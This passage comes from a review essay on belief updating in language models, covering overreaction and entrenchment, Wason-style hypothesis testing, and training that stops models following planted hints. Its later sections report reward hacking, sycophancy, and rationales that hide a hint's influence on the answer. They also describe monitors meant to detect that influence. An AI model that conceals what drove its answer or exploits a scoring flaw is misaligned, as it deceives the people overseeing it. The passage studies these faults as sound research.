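where σ² is the variance of the errors and V is the variance of the true beliefs. If true beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the errors one of 0.1, the score is −0.01/0.10, or −0.10. Such errors can't explain He and colleagues' positive scores and may even have hidden some entrenchment. However, the formula assumes that the error at one step is independent of the error at the next, and GPT-4o rated all the steps of a chain of thought in a single response.

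Akke and colleagues correct for this by replacing the starting belief with the belief measured one step earlier, whose error is unrelated to those in the change:

corrected score = Cov(Δb_t, b_{t−1}) / Cov(b_t, b_{t−1})

Here Cov is the covariance, which measures how two quantities vary together. For a simulated rational reasoner, the correction moved the score from −0.035 to 0.002.

They then applied it to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models, which chose chemistry and biology experiments over ten rounds and saw the results after each. All five overreacted to the results, even when the researchers had replaced the chemical names with unrelated words. A second test also showed overreaction. For a Bayesian, the expected sum of squared changes in belief equals the expected fall in uncertainty (measured as 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities), but the models' beliefs moved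 more than their uncertainty fell.

This is compatible with He and colleagues' findings, because their models received no new facts while they reasoned step by step. A model may become surer of its opinion when it has only its own text to go on and still overreact to new data. But Akke and colleagues' result has the opposite weakness to the result about underconfidence, since a model that starts out overconfident will seem to overreact when data correct it. Beliefs moved about three times as much after the first results as after later ones, which is consistent with such a correction.

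A model's beliefs can also drift without new evidence. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question many times in a row. Its average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The only new text it read was its own answers.

The most serious limitation for studying explaining away is that a model could ignore all evidence and still pass both tests. Its beliefs would never change, so the slope, the movement and the fall in uncertainty would all be zero. To detect such a model, researchers need to know how far its beliefs should have moved. Some also train models to match a known correct probability.

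### Showing or hiding the model's first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, did have such a standard. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model from Google, to choose between two latitudes for a city, and calculated its confidence from the probabilities it gave the two options. Gemma then received advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, and answered again. The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it or was blank. Gemma could see its first answer in half the trials. In the other half, the researchers replaced it with "xx" so that Gemma had no record of its choice, which psychologists can't do with people because they remember what they chose.

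| Measure | First answer visible | First answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer, all trials | 13.1% | 32.5% |
| Changed its answer after opposing advice | 39.2% | 85.0% |
| Confidence in first answer minus Bayesian confidence, blank advice | +0.21 | 0.00 |
| Confidence in first answer minus Bayesian confidence, opposing advice | +0.09 | −0.30 |

Seeing its own answer made Gemma more confident in it, although the answer told it nothing new about the city. This is a choice-supportive bias, the tendency to favour an option because one has chosen it. Gemma was not simply copying. When the question was which of two numbers is even, and the researchers replaced its correct answer with the wrong one, it changed the answer 74.5% of the time. (It therefore kept an obviously wrong answer about a quarter of the time.)

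The bias disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from the model's drive to stay consistent with its own choices. However, that prompt also described the other model's accuracy as unknown, which alone might have made Gemma give the answer less weight.

Gemma also gave opposing advice too much weight. When its first answer was hidden, opposing advice lowered its confidence on average 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule prescribes, while agreeing advice raised it about 1.1 times as much. When there are two options, an adviser who is right 50% of the time provides no information, so a Bayesian would ignore the advice. Gemma switched answers more often than not unless its initial confidence was above 0.77.

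A worked example shows how both biases can operate at once. Suppose that Gemma is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. The odds fall from 4 to 4 × 0.3/0.7, or about 1.7, so a Bayesian would be 63% confident and keep the answer. If Gemma's confidence falls 2.6 times as far, it drops to about 37% and Gemma switches. If it can see its first answer, Kumaran and colleagues' estimates are a fall of twice the correct size and a boost of 0.21, which together leave it at about 67%. It keeps its answer and ends up close to the correct confidence, because two errors have nearly cancelled out. (The estimates are averages over many conditions, so the example is only a rough guide.)

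Someone who saw only the second case might call Gemma stubborn and try to make it more open to criticism, which would worsen one of its two errors. Hiding the first answer would remove the other error but leave Gemma easily swayed by bad advice. The effect of seeing the first answer also differs between models. GPT-4o changed its answer after opposing advice 88% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 84% when it was visible, so seeing the answer made little difference. This fits how readily it accepts almost any argument from a clinician. OpenAI's o1-preview was more like Gemma, at 82% when the answer was hidden and 36% when it was visible. All of these models are old, and newer ones may behave differently.

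Advice also differs from other evidence because it is someone's opinion. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may have made models too deferential to others' opinions. A model could therefore defer to a critic and still dismiss a blood test result.

### Withdrawing support for an answer

Models can also give up a verdict when they should keep it. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested ten open-weight models on choosing between three candidates. The rule was to take the one with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. In one example, A has 7 points, B has 9, C has 5, and B has priority. The model chooses B. The researchers then withdraw the statement that B has priority and ask again. B is still correct because it has the highest score. In matching cases, another candidate has the highest score,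 so the answer should change.

All the models' first answers were correct. After the withdrawal, the models were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should have changed but only 46.7% of the time when it should have stayed the same. The table includes three other tasks, one on tracking a changing situation (bAbI) and two on logical deduction (FOLIO and ProofWriter).

| Task | Correct at first | Should keep answer, no reasoning | Should keep answer, brief reasoning | Should change answer, no reasoning | Should change answer, brief reasoning |
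|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 100% | 46.7% | 74.5% | 93.1% | 91.8% |
| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5% | 79.8% | 56.4% | 80.1% |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% | 53.5% | 81.3% | 80.9% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% | 41.2% | 42.3% | 58.4% |

One misreading could explain much of the result for the candidates. If a model takes the withdrawal to mean that B is no longer eligible, it will pick the best of the others, which is always right when the answer should change and always wrong when it should not. In some of the written reasoning, models excluded the candidate who had lost priority and compared the other two. Models may also take the repeated question as a sign that a different answer is wanted. Models varied widely; when the answer should stay the same, Qwen3-14B was right 17% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 91%.

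Telling the models to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy in these cases by an average of only 3.2 percentage points across the four tasks. Fine-tuning on examples of a task raised accuracy on that task by 31 to 53 points, but models trained on the candidates gained only 2 to 6 points on the other tasks. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned the regularities of each task rather than a general ability to reassess evidence.

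The experiment covers only fairly small models and explicit withdrawals. Losing a reason is also different from meeting contrary evidence. But the experiment shows that a willingness to revise is not enough. A doctor who learns that a laboratory mixed up one test should discard that result and check whether the remaining findings still support the diagnosis.

### Patterns across cases and faults in a single answer

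These tests can reveal biases that a reader of rationales would miss. For example, the slight distortions in family doctors' ratings of new findings were hard to spot in a transcript but were visible in averages. Kumaran and colleagues' method doesn't use a written rationale, so a persuasive one cannot skew the results.

The Martingale Score is an average over many questions, so it can't show whether a model handled the evidence well in any single answer. A model with a score of 0.1 may have handled a particular patient's evidence perfectly. A rise in its confidence from 0.8 to 0.88 doesn't prove otherwise, because a rational doctor's confidence also rises after most tests of the kind in the BNP example. A model with a score of zero may still have mishandled the evidence in a given answer, since entrenchment on some questions can offset overreaction on others. By contrast, a reader who finds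 "probably a laboratory error" in a rationale can check that claim against the laboratory's records.

Hiding the model's first answer could bring the two approaches closer together. An investigator could run the case of the breathless patient many times, showing the model its own earlier diagnosis of heart failure in some runs and hiding it in others, instead of giving it opposing hints. If the model attributed the conflicting result to a laboratory error much more often when the diagnosis was shown, that would be evidence of bias in this case, though still not in any single response.

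## Training models to test against their own guesses

A model that chooses its own tests can keep a wrong answer without misreading any evidence, because it may never run a test that could count against the answer. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason designed a game to detect this in people. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted the game for language models and then trained models to play it better.

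### The 2-4-6 task

Wason told participants that the numbers 2-4-6 fit a rule he had in mind, and asked them to discover it. They could propose other sets of three numbers, or triples, and hear whether each one fit. Suppose a solver guesses "even numbers rising by two" and runs these tests:

| Triple | Fits the guess? | Experimenter's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 6-8-10 | Yes | Yes |
| 20-22-24 | Yes | Yes |
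| 100-102-104 | Yes | Yes |
| 1-3-5 | No | Yes |
| 6-4-2 | No | No |

The rule is any three numbers in rising order. A solver who stops after the third test has heard only "yes" and will announce the wrong rule. More tests of the same kind would not help, because any three even numbers rising by two are also in rising order. "Yes" is certain under both the guess and the true rule, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The fourth test refutes the guess, which predicted "no". The fifth triple also doesn't fit the guess, but the guess correctly predicted "no", so this test doesn't refute it.

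Six of Wason's 29 participants announced the right rule at their first attempt, as Jhaveri and colleagues recount. On average, these six had proposed 1.79 triples that contradicted their guess for every one that fit it. The figure for the others was 0.24. Jhaveri and colleagues calculate the same ratio for models, pooling all the games and counting tests only until the model first states the correct rule:

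ratio = tests incompatible with the current guess / tests compatible with it

A ratio of 0.25 means that one test in five goes against the guess. Jhaveri and colleagues treat a low ratio as confirmation bias.

### When a confirming test can refute a guess

*Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) objects that a low ratio need not be a fault. It calls a test that fits the guess a positive test, and one that breaks it a negative test. Either kind can refute a guess, depending on how the guess relates to the true rule. Suppose the guess is "rising by two". If the rule is "any rising numbers", only a negative test can refute the guess. If the rule is "three even numbers", both kinds can, and the positive test 1-3-5 does so because the answer will be "no". If the rule is "consecutive even numbers", the guess is too broad, so only a positive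 test can refute it.

Wason deliberately chose a rule broader than the ones 2-4-6 brings to mind. Elsewhere, Klayman and Ha argue, positive tests are often the better choice. Suppose that 50 people in 1,000 have a disease, and that a theory about who gets it picks out 50 people, 30 of them correctly (invented figures). Examining someone the theory picks out has a 40% chance of revealing a mistake, since 20 of the 50 are healthy. Examining someone else has a 2% chance, since the 20 missed patients are scattered among 950 people. In general, if the guess and the truth each cover a share *t* of all cases,

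chance that a positive test refutes / chance that a negative test refutes = (1 − *t*) / *t*

This is 19 in the example, and it is above 1 whenever what is being explained occurs in fewer than half of cases.

A doctor who suspects heart failure and orders a BNP test, expecting a high result, is also running a positive test. It is still a good test because the result helps distinguish heart failure from other conditions, whatever the doctor expects.

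Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge the objection and reply that their hidden rules are generally broad, as Wason's was. That is only partly true of their games. One game opens with −1, −81, −91, which fits four of their rules: all the numbers end in 1, all are negative, they fall in order, and the last is the smallest. A model that guesses "falling in order" and tests 9-6-3 has run a compatible test. If the hidden rule is "all negative" or "all end in 1", the answer will be "no", which shows that the guess is wrong. The wrong guess would survive only if the rule were "the last is the smallest". In the ratio, the test counts as a sign of bias whichever rule is hidden.

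### Two prompts borrowed from experiments on people

Jhaveri and colleagues tried two prompts that psychologists developed for human solvers. The first is an instruction to think in opposites by picking one feature of the known triple and testing a triple with the opposite feature. Starting from 2-4-6, a solver might test odd numbers (1-3-5), uneven steps (2-4-10) and falling numbers (6-4-2). Only the falling triple gets a "no", so the order is the one feature that matters.

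Branchini, Burro and Bianchi (2023), in *Training People to Think in Opposites Facilitates the Falsification Process*, found that 78% of people trained in this method discovered Wason's rule, compared with 37% of untrained people. But the training also made people list the features of the triple, which might have helped by itself. Branchini, Bianchi and Burro (2025), in *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task*, therefore added a group that listed features without looking for opposites. Only 38% of that group succeeded, so the opposites seem to be what helped. (The rates for the other two groups are identical to those from 2023, so the experiments may share participants.)

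In the second prompt, called dual-goal, triples that fit the hidden rule are called DAX and all others MED, and the solver must describe the rule for each. Gale and Ball (2006), in *Dual-goal facilitation in Wason's 2–4–6 task*, report that this version raises people's success from about 20% to over 60%. Klayman and Ha point out that people given two rules ran even fewer negative tests than usual, because they treated MED as a second guess and looked for triples that fit it. Those triples also showed them where DAX ended. People can therefore find the rule without trying to prove themselves wrong, if they have a second hypothesis to pursue.

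### Language models in the number game

Jhaveri and colleagues tested eight models, three of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, so their results list eleven "models". Each played 80 test games per prompt. A game lasted 45 rounds, and in each round the model stated a guess, proposed a triple and was told whether it fit. The table shows averages of their results.

| Prompt | Rules found, with reasoning | Ratio, with reasoning | Rules found, without reasoning | Ratio, without reasoning |
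|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42% | 0.30 | 19% | 0.44 |
| Think in opposites | 55% | 0.46 | 25% | 0.50 |
| Dual-goal | 57% | 0.65 | 13% | 0.46 |

Jhaveri and colleagues report that the prompts raised the average discovery rate from 42% to 56% in the six settings with reasoning. Across all eleven settings, it rose from 32% to 39%. With reasoning, both prompts clearly improved both measures. Without it, neither prompt reliably changed the ratio, and the dual-goal prompt made discovery less likely. Models that didn't reason first wrote only about ten tokens (words or parts of words) per turn, which left little room to follow a procedure. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4o found a rule only when its first guess was right, so testing didn't help it find any others.

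The scoring is generous because a model succeeds if any of its guesses matches the rule, even if it later abandons that guess. A prompt that makes a model try more varied triples may also make it state more varied guesses, which could explain some of the gain.

The two prompts also helped with different rules. The dual-goal prompt's gains seem concentrated in one category, although Jhaveri and colleagues write that the effects do not seem to be. In the reasoning settings, about 70% of that prompt's net gain came from the three rules about positive and negative numbers, where average success rose from 14% to 72%. It did slightly worse than the ordinary prompt on rules about properties such as being prime.

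Switching on reasoning made the Qwen3 models more successful but also, by this measure, more biased. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, found 33% of the rules without reasoning and 41% with it, while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The two smaller Qwen3 models showed the same pattern. Perhaps some of the incompatible tests that the models ran without reasoning were careless slips, or perhaps reasoning helped them think of better guesses.

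Another check suggests that testing against the guess is not enough to raise success. Jhaveri and colleagues gave three reasoning models a list of 12 possible rules, told them all were equally likely, and allowed four tests. Thinking in opposites roughly doubled the ratio for Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, but the 14B model's success stayed at 79% and the 32B model's rose only from 77% to 79%. Jhaveri and colleagues suggest that the task was too easy for the choice of tests to matter much, although the models still failed in about a fifth of the games.

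*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) found a similar bias in 12 mostly newer models, using categories instead of numbers. A model might see three vertebrates, such as a bat, a seabird and a tarsier, when the hidden rule is "animals". The examples encourage a guess that is too narrow, which only a negative test can refute. Bertolazzi and colleagues criticise Jhaveri's team for not tracking how each guess related to the hidden rule. In their own study, GPT-5-mini labelled this relation at every turn, and nearly all the models guessed too narrowly more than half the time.

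In these games, models that ran more negative tests found more rules. GPT-5.2-Chat used positive tests 27% of the time and solved 75% of its games. Models without reasoning used them 66% to 82% of the time, and the best of these models solved 41%. This supports the link between one-sided testing and failure, but only in games designed to put positive testing at a disadvantage. Poor guesses mattered too. In 92% of the games GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it had at least once guessed a rule about the words themselves, such as their first letter or number of vowels.

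Bertolazzi and colleagues found that reasoning models were generally less biased, but they compared different models. Jhaveri and colleagues isolated the effect of reasoning better by switching it on and off in the same model, though they did this in only one family of models.

### Training the habit without the prompt

A prompt helps only when someone remembers to include it. Jhaveri and colleagues therefore used distillation, which trains one model (the student) to imitate the output of another (the teacher). The teacher can also be the same model working under a better prompt. The training has four steps:

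1. The teacher plays 1,600 games with the think-in-opposites prompt. At 45 tests per game, this produces 72,000 examples of a test and the reasoning behind it, including examples from games the teacher lost.
2. The researchers replace the think-in-opposites prompt in each example with the ordinary one, leaving the rest of the game unchanged.
3. They fine-tune the student to reproduce the teacher's reasoning and test from the ordinary prompt and the game so far.
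4. They test the student with the ordinary prompt on rules that were not in the training games.

The third step minimises the average of

loss = −Σ log P(y_i | ordinary prompt, game so far, y_1 … y_{i−1})

where y_i is the *i*-th token of the teacher's response. The loss is low when the student finds each of the teacher's tokens probable. Because the prompt no longer mentions opposites, the student can match the teacher only by learning to test them unprompted. The examples exclude the teacher's guesses, so the student copies how the teacher explores and not which rules it names.

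| Student | Trained on | Rules found | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No extra training | 21% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-8B | Its own games with the opposites prompt | 35% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | The 32B model's games with the ordinary prompt | 44% | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | The 32B model's games with the opposites prompt | 59% | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-32B | No extra training | 41% | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-32B | Its own games with the opposites prompt | 64% | 0.33 |

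The 32B model did about as well after training as it had with the prompt (61%). The 8B model's gain from its own games was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053).

The 8B model also more than doubled its success by copying the 32B model's ordinary games, even though the 32B model was just as biased in those games as the untrained 8B model. The small change in the 8B model's ratio could be due to chance. Much of what it learned from the 32B model was therefore probably better reasoning in general. Thinking in opposites added another 15 percentage points to its success rate.

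### Transfer to machines and mathematics

The students had trained only on number rules. To see whether the habit carried over, Jhaveri and colleagues used the Blicket test, which developmental psychologists designed to study causal reasoning in children. Some objects are "blickets", which control a machine. Depending on the rule, the machine turns on with all the blickets, at least one, or exactly one. The model places objects on the machine, sees whether it turns on, and must identify both the blickets and the rule. The table shows success in 192 games.

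| Model | No training, ordinary prompt | Trained on number games, ordinary prompt | No training, opposites prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 32% | 34% | 40% |
| Qwen3-32B | 57% | 77% | 86% |

The 32B model kept about two thirds of the benefit of direct prompting. The 8B model's gain could easily be due to chance. The 8B student that learned from the larger model had done very well on number rules, but it reached only 38% here, which was not a reliable improvement either.

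For mathematics, the models attempted difficult competition problems. After each wrong answer, the researchers told the model it was wrong and asked it to review its work and try again, up to five times. On AIME 2025, an American competition for school students, the trained 8B model eventually solved 60% of the problems and the untrained one 33%. On a harder set called Beyond AIME, the trained model solved 40% and the untrained one 30%. Both differences were statistically significant. Training improved the 32B model from 73% to 80% on AIME 2025 and from 52% to 54% on Beyond AIME, but neither gain was significant.

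Jhaveri and colleagues suggest that the 32B model had less room to improve. That is plausible for AIME 2025, but the untrained model failed nearly half of the Beyond AIME problems. The results are also hard to attribute to one general habit, because the larger model improved reliably only with the machine and the smaller one only in mathematics. The final scores also include problems that a model solved at its first attempt, so a higher score could reflect better first answers rather than better correction.

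In the mathematics test, the researchers also tell the model that its answer is wrong. The model has to find another approach, but it skips the hardest part of changing its mind, which is recognising from the evidence that its answer is wrong.

### Seeking evidence and interpreting it

Jhaveri and colleagues study how models select evidence, which they explicitly distinguish from how models interpret it. Klayman and Ha had similarly distinguished choosing tests from discrediting or reinterpreting unwelcome results, and explaining away falls into the second category. In the number game, the answer is always "yes" or "no" and always correct, so a model has no reason to dismiss it as an error. A model could learn to seek out the test most likely to refute its diagnosis and still dismiss the result as a laboratory error.

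How much this training could help depends on where a model goes wrong. In Braitsch and colleagues' study, the models diagnosing blood cancers often did not request the decisive results, and they might have done so if they had been trained to look for contrary evidence. The training would probably have helped the agents in the gene-network experiments less, because they nearly always obtained evidence that could distinguish between competing hypotheses but then failed to work out what it implied.

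Jhaveri and colleagues did not test their trained models on diagnosis, and the method would need adapting. Someone playing the number game can invent a triple with any feature, but a doctor cannot remove the swelling from the breathless patient's ankles to see whether he still has heart failure, and can only choose among the available tests. A useful equivalent would be to ask which test result would differ most between heart failure and lung disease, which requires medical knowledge. The dual-goal prompt may be easier to adapt because it resembles the instruction to consider an alternative diagnosis, which helped doctors in some debiasing trials.

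Researchers could also use the number game to study interpretation by making some of the answers wrong at a rate they tell the model, as Gorman did with human participants. Suppose 10% of answers are wrong, and a model gives "even numbers rising by two" a probability of 80% and "any rising numbers" 20%. It tests 1-3-5 and gets the answer "yes". That answer has a probability of 0.1 under the first rule and 0.9 under the second, so the odds for the first rule fall from 4 to about 0.44, a probability of 31%. If the model repeats the test and gets "yes" again, and the errors are independent, the probability falls to about 5%. A model that called the first "yes" an error and kept its guess without repeating the test would be explaining the evidence away.

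## Training rationales to reveal what changed the answer

When a question contains a hint such as "a cardiologist suspects heart failure", the paired-prompt test often shows that the hint changed the model's answer although the rationale never mentions it. To correct this, developers can train the model to give the answer it would have given without the hint, which is called consistency training. Or they can accept that the model may follow the hint and train it to disclose the hint's influence in its rationale.

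### Training models to ignore a hint

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, asked GPT-3.5 questions without hints and kept its rationales and answers. They then added a user's suggested answer to each question and fine-tuned the model to reproduce its original response. The method needs no answer key because the model's own responses are the training targets. The suggested answers were chosen at random, so the model could ignore them without losing useful information.

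The table shows how much more often the model chose a particular wrong option when the prompt favoured it. (For "Are you sure?", it shows how often the model changed a correct answer.)

| Influence | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| User's suggestion (used in training) | 23% | 3% |
| "Are you sure?" | 50% | 17% |
| Wrong answer inserted as the model's own | 33% | 25% |
| Argument for a wrong option | 67% | 59% |
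| Average of eight influences not used in training | 43% | 27% |

Training on one kind of hint therefore gave some protection against other kinds, but little against a written argument, which resembles evidence more than any other influence in the table. Chua and colleagues suggest that the model copies flawed steps from the argument, whereas other hints draw it towards a particular answer.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compared Chua's method with a new one that trains the model's activations on the hinted question to resemble those on the original question. Gemma 3 27B resisted a user's wrong suggestion 68% of the time before training and about 80% after either method. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already resisted 86% of the time, reached 89% with Chua's method and 87% with the new one.

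Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that models trained on a fixed set of responses tend to memorise their wording. In their method, the student writes its own response to the hinted question. The teacher, a frozen copy of the same model, sees the question without the hint and calculates how probable it finds each token of that response. For token y_t, the penalty is

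δ_t = log P_student(y_t | hinted question, earlier tokens) − log P_teacher(y_t | original question, earlier tokens)

The penalty is large when the student writes text that the teacher would give a low probability without the hint. On average, the three models chose the user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after training with Chua's method and 8.1% after training with the new one.

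One question was about how inflation affects saving and came with the hint "THE ANSWER IS C". Option C was that inflation forces households to save more. After training with Chua's method, Qwen3-8B still generated an argument for C, that people must save more to maintain their standard of living. After the newer training, it generated an argument that inflation discourages saving, which was the correct option.

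### Correct hints lose their influence too

These evaluations used only hints that pointed to wrong answers, so they could not show whether the models had also stopped following correct ones. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested this in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, using four consistency-training methods on two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They added a hint to questions that the models had answered wrongly, pointing either to the correct option or to another wrong one. Before training, the models followed both kinds of hint more than half the time. Training reduced both rates by similar amounts, with the reduction for correct hints between 2 percentage points smaller and 7 points larger than for wrong hints.

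Gupta and colleagues want a model to keep following correct hints while resisting wrong ones, but a model that doesn't know the answer can hardly tell them apart. It may, however, know how reliable the source is. In the earlier example of an expert who is right 80% of the time, the expert's choice had a likelihood ratio of 12, and the model was right to switch. Consistency training teaches a model to treat that ratio as 1. This was reasonable for the training data here, in which only about 20% of the hints were correct, but it would be a mistake with a reliable cardiologist.

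Gupta and colleagues also tried training targets that treated the hint as right 80% of the time. The influence of correct and wrong hints still fell together, but by less. This is roughly what should happen when a model learns one fixed level of trust in hints. Gupta and colleagues cite more promising work by Wang and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning with hints that were correct half the time and rewarded correct answers. Those models kept their performance when the hint was right.

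The position of the hint also mattered. The training hints all came before the question, and when the same hints came at the end of the prompt, two of the four methods removed less than a tenth of the harmful influence. A doctor's opinion can appear anywhere in a patient's notes, so this kind of training would need hints in many positions.

Consistency training also requires someone to decide beforehand which text is irrelevant. To the model, a normal BNP result is just more text in the prompt. If developers trained the model to give the same diagnosis with and without that result, they would teach it to ignore contrary evidence. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge a milder version of this risk, that models may learn to ignore too much.

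Consistency training can also reinforce a fault that a model already has. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested it on models deliberately given particular faults. The training suppressed some of these faults but increased sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users. They recommend reducing sycophancy by other means before consistency training.

### Training models to admit a hint's influence

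Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, pursued the second aim with a method called verbalization fine-tuning. They first found questions on which a hint had changed Llama 3.1 8B's answer without being mentioned in its rationale. They then had Claude 4 Sonnet edit the rationale Llama had written when it wasn't shown the hint, so that it gave the hint as the reason for the hinted answer. Finally, they fine-tuned Llama on these edited rationales, along with examples in which the hint had made no difference.

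They next put the model under pressure to follow hints. In a round of reinforcement learning, the scoring rule rewarded wrong answers whenever a hint pointed to them. Exploiting such a flaw in a scoring rule is called reward hacking. The main measure was the share of all responses in which a hint changed the answer without the rationale admitting it:

undisclosed influence = (1 − disclosure rate) × rate at which hints changed the answer

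The table shows results for kinds of hint that the fine-tuning had not included.

| Training before reinforcement learning | Disclosure before | Undisclosed influence before | Disclosure after | Undisclosed influence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 9% | 11% | 88% |
| Consistency training | 4% | 2.5% | 1% | 99% |
| Verbalization fine-tuning | 43% | 6% | 94% | 6% |

Before the reinforcement learning, the model given consistency training showed the least undisclosed influence from hints because it seldom followed them. Afterwards, all three models followed hints almost every time, and only the one trained to disclose their influence usually did so. Consistency training had lowered the disclosure rate. A developer who uses it may therefore lose disclosure as a warning sign if later training makes the model follow hints again.

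The 94% figure somewhat overstates how well the method works. By the end of training, hints determined nearly every answer, so a model could achieve a high disclosure rate by always claiming to have followed the hint. Turpin and colleagues found that the model came close to doing so. Earlier in training, it was better at reporting influence only when there was some. They measured this by averaging the share of influenced answers for which the model disclosed the influence and the share of uninfluenced answers for which it claimed none. This average peaked at 77% during training and later fell to 57%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

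### Counterfactual simulation training

A rationale that admits a hint's influence should let a reader predict what the model would have answered without it. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turn this prediction into a training signal. Their method has five steps:

1. The researchers take a question with two options and add a hint. The version without the hint is the counterfactual question.
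2. The model answers both versions, writing a rationale each time.
3. A second model, the simulator, reads the hinted question with the rationale and answer, and predicts the model's answer to the counterfactual question. The rationale counts as faithful if the prediction is correct.
4. If the prediction is wrong, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the rationale to state whether the hint changed the answer. It has up to ten attempts to produce a version from which the simulator predicts correctly.
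5. The researchers train the model towards the faithful rationales and away from the misleading ones. They then repeat steps 2 to 5, for up to six rounds.

Leaving out a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite, the loss for each question is

loss = −R log P(faithful rationale and answer | question) − 0.4 R log(1 − P(misleading rationale and answer | question))

The first term is small when the model assigns high probability to the faithful response, and the second is small when it assigns low probability to the misleading response. The weight R depends on a second prediction, which the simulator makes from the answer alone. R rises to 5 when the rationale changes the simulator's prediction from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

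In one example, a man sets fire to waste paper in a restaurant's toilets to slip out without paying, and the fire chars the ceiling. The question is why he is guilty of arson, which the law in the example defines as malicious burning. Option A is that he lit the fire to commit an unlawful act, and option B is that he was reckless about damaging the restaurant. The hint attributes answer B to Robert Sapolsky, a Stanford professor known for work in neuroscience.

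Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, chose A without the hint and B with it. Before training, its rationale mentioned Sapolsky, noted that the question was a legal one, and then argued that recklessness is enough for malice. From this, a simulator would probably predict that the model would choose B without the hint too. After training, the rationale argued for A and then added, "I will defer to his judgment and change my answer to agree with him." From this, the simulator can correctly predict that the model would choose A without the hint.

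Hase and Potts describe the argument for A as the correct legal reasoning. But under the usual common-law rule, malice in arson means intending the burning or recklessly risking it, and a plan to commit some other offence is not enough. The professor's answer therefore appears to be right. If so, the first rationale contained the better legal argument even though it omitted the hint's influence, and the second disclosed that influence but was wrong about the law.

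### Results on persuasive hints

Plain accuracy is a poor measure of how well a monitor detects a hint's influence. Suppose hints change 20 answers out of 100. A monitor that never reports any influence is right 80% of the time but useless. Hase and Potts therefore use the G-mean, the geometric mean of two rates:

G-mean = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers correctly cleared)

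The useless monitor, which never raises an alarm, scores √(0 × 1), or 0. One that detects 64% of the influenced answers and raises no false alarms scores 80%. A monitor that always raises an alarm also scores 0, so a model cannot do well by attributing every answer to the hint.

On MMLU, a collection of general knowledge questions, training raised the G-mean for gpt-oss-120b by about 35 points. On four other question sets covering logic, ethics and law, the G-mean rose by 31 to 48 points. In a separate test, a smaller model trained only on MMLU improved from 25% to 72% on medical board exam questions. Describing the test to Qwen3-235B in a prompt raised its G-mean by only 11 points, while training raised it by 36.

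Rewriting the misleading rationales also worked better than reinforcement learning alone. With rewriting, gpt-oss-120b reached a G-mean of 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning took more than ten hours. Rewriting led to higher scores on unfamiliar hints, 81% compared with about 67%.

On MMLU, counterfactual simulation training improved the G-mean by 27 points and verbalization fine-tuning improved it by 5. The comparison favours counterfactual simulation training because it measures how much rationales help a simulator, which is what that method trains them to do. It also omits the later reinforcement learning that encouraged the model to follow hints, the stage at which verbalization fine-tuning had worked best.

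The method helped much less with more varied counterfactuals, for which another model wrote a related question instead of removing a hint. For example, the new question might ask about a different substance or replace "most" with "least". The simulator's accuracy improved by only about 2 points. On two of the four main sets of questions, the improvement came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, not from better rationales. Accuracy did not improve on MMLU.

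Hase and Potts suggest a reason, based on a version of the experiment in which the hint appeared only in the counterfactual question. Since a rationale can't cover everything that might change, the model had to guess which hint to discuss, and it often chose the wrong one.

### Hints against an answer

All the hints so far favoured an answer. A hint against an answer is closer to contrary evidence, such as the normal BNP in a patient with suspected heart failure. Hase and Potts tested four hints of this kind on Qwen3-235B. Two cited a professor who rejected an answer, one marked an option with the comment "INCORRECT answer", and one placed a false answer key before the question.

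| Kind of hint | How often it changed the answer | G-mean before training | G-mean after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| For an answer | 22% | 34% | 72% |
| Against an answer | 18% | 53% | 57% |

The two kinds of hint changed the model's answer about equally often, but training barely improved the detection of hints against an answer. This failure is more serious than a lack of transfer from one kind of hint to the other, because training and testing used the same four hints. The model learned to handle the training questions perfectly but still did poorly on new ones.

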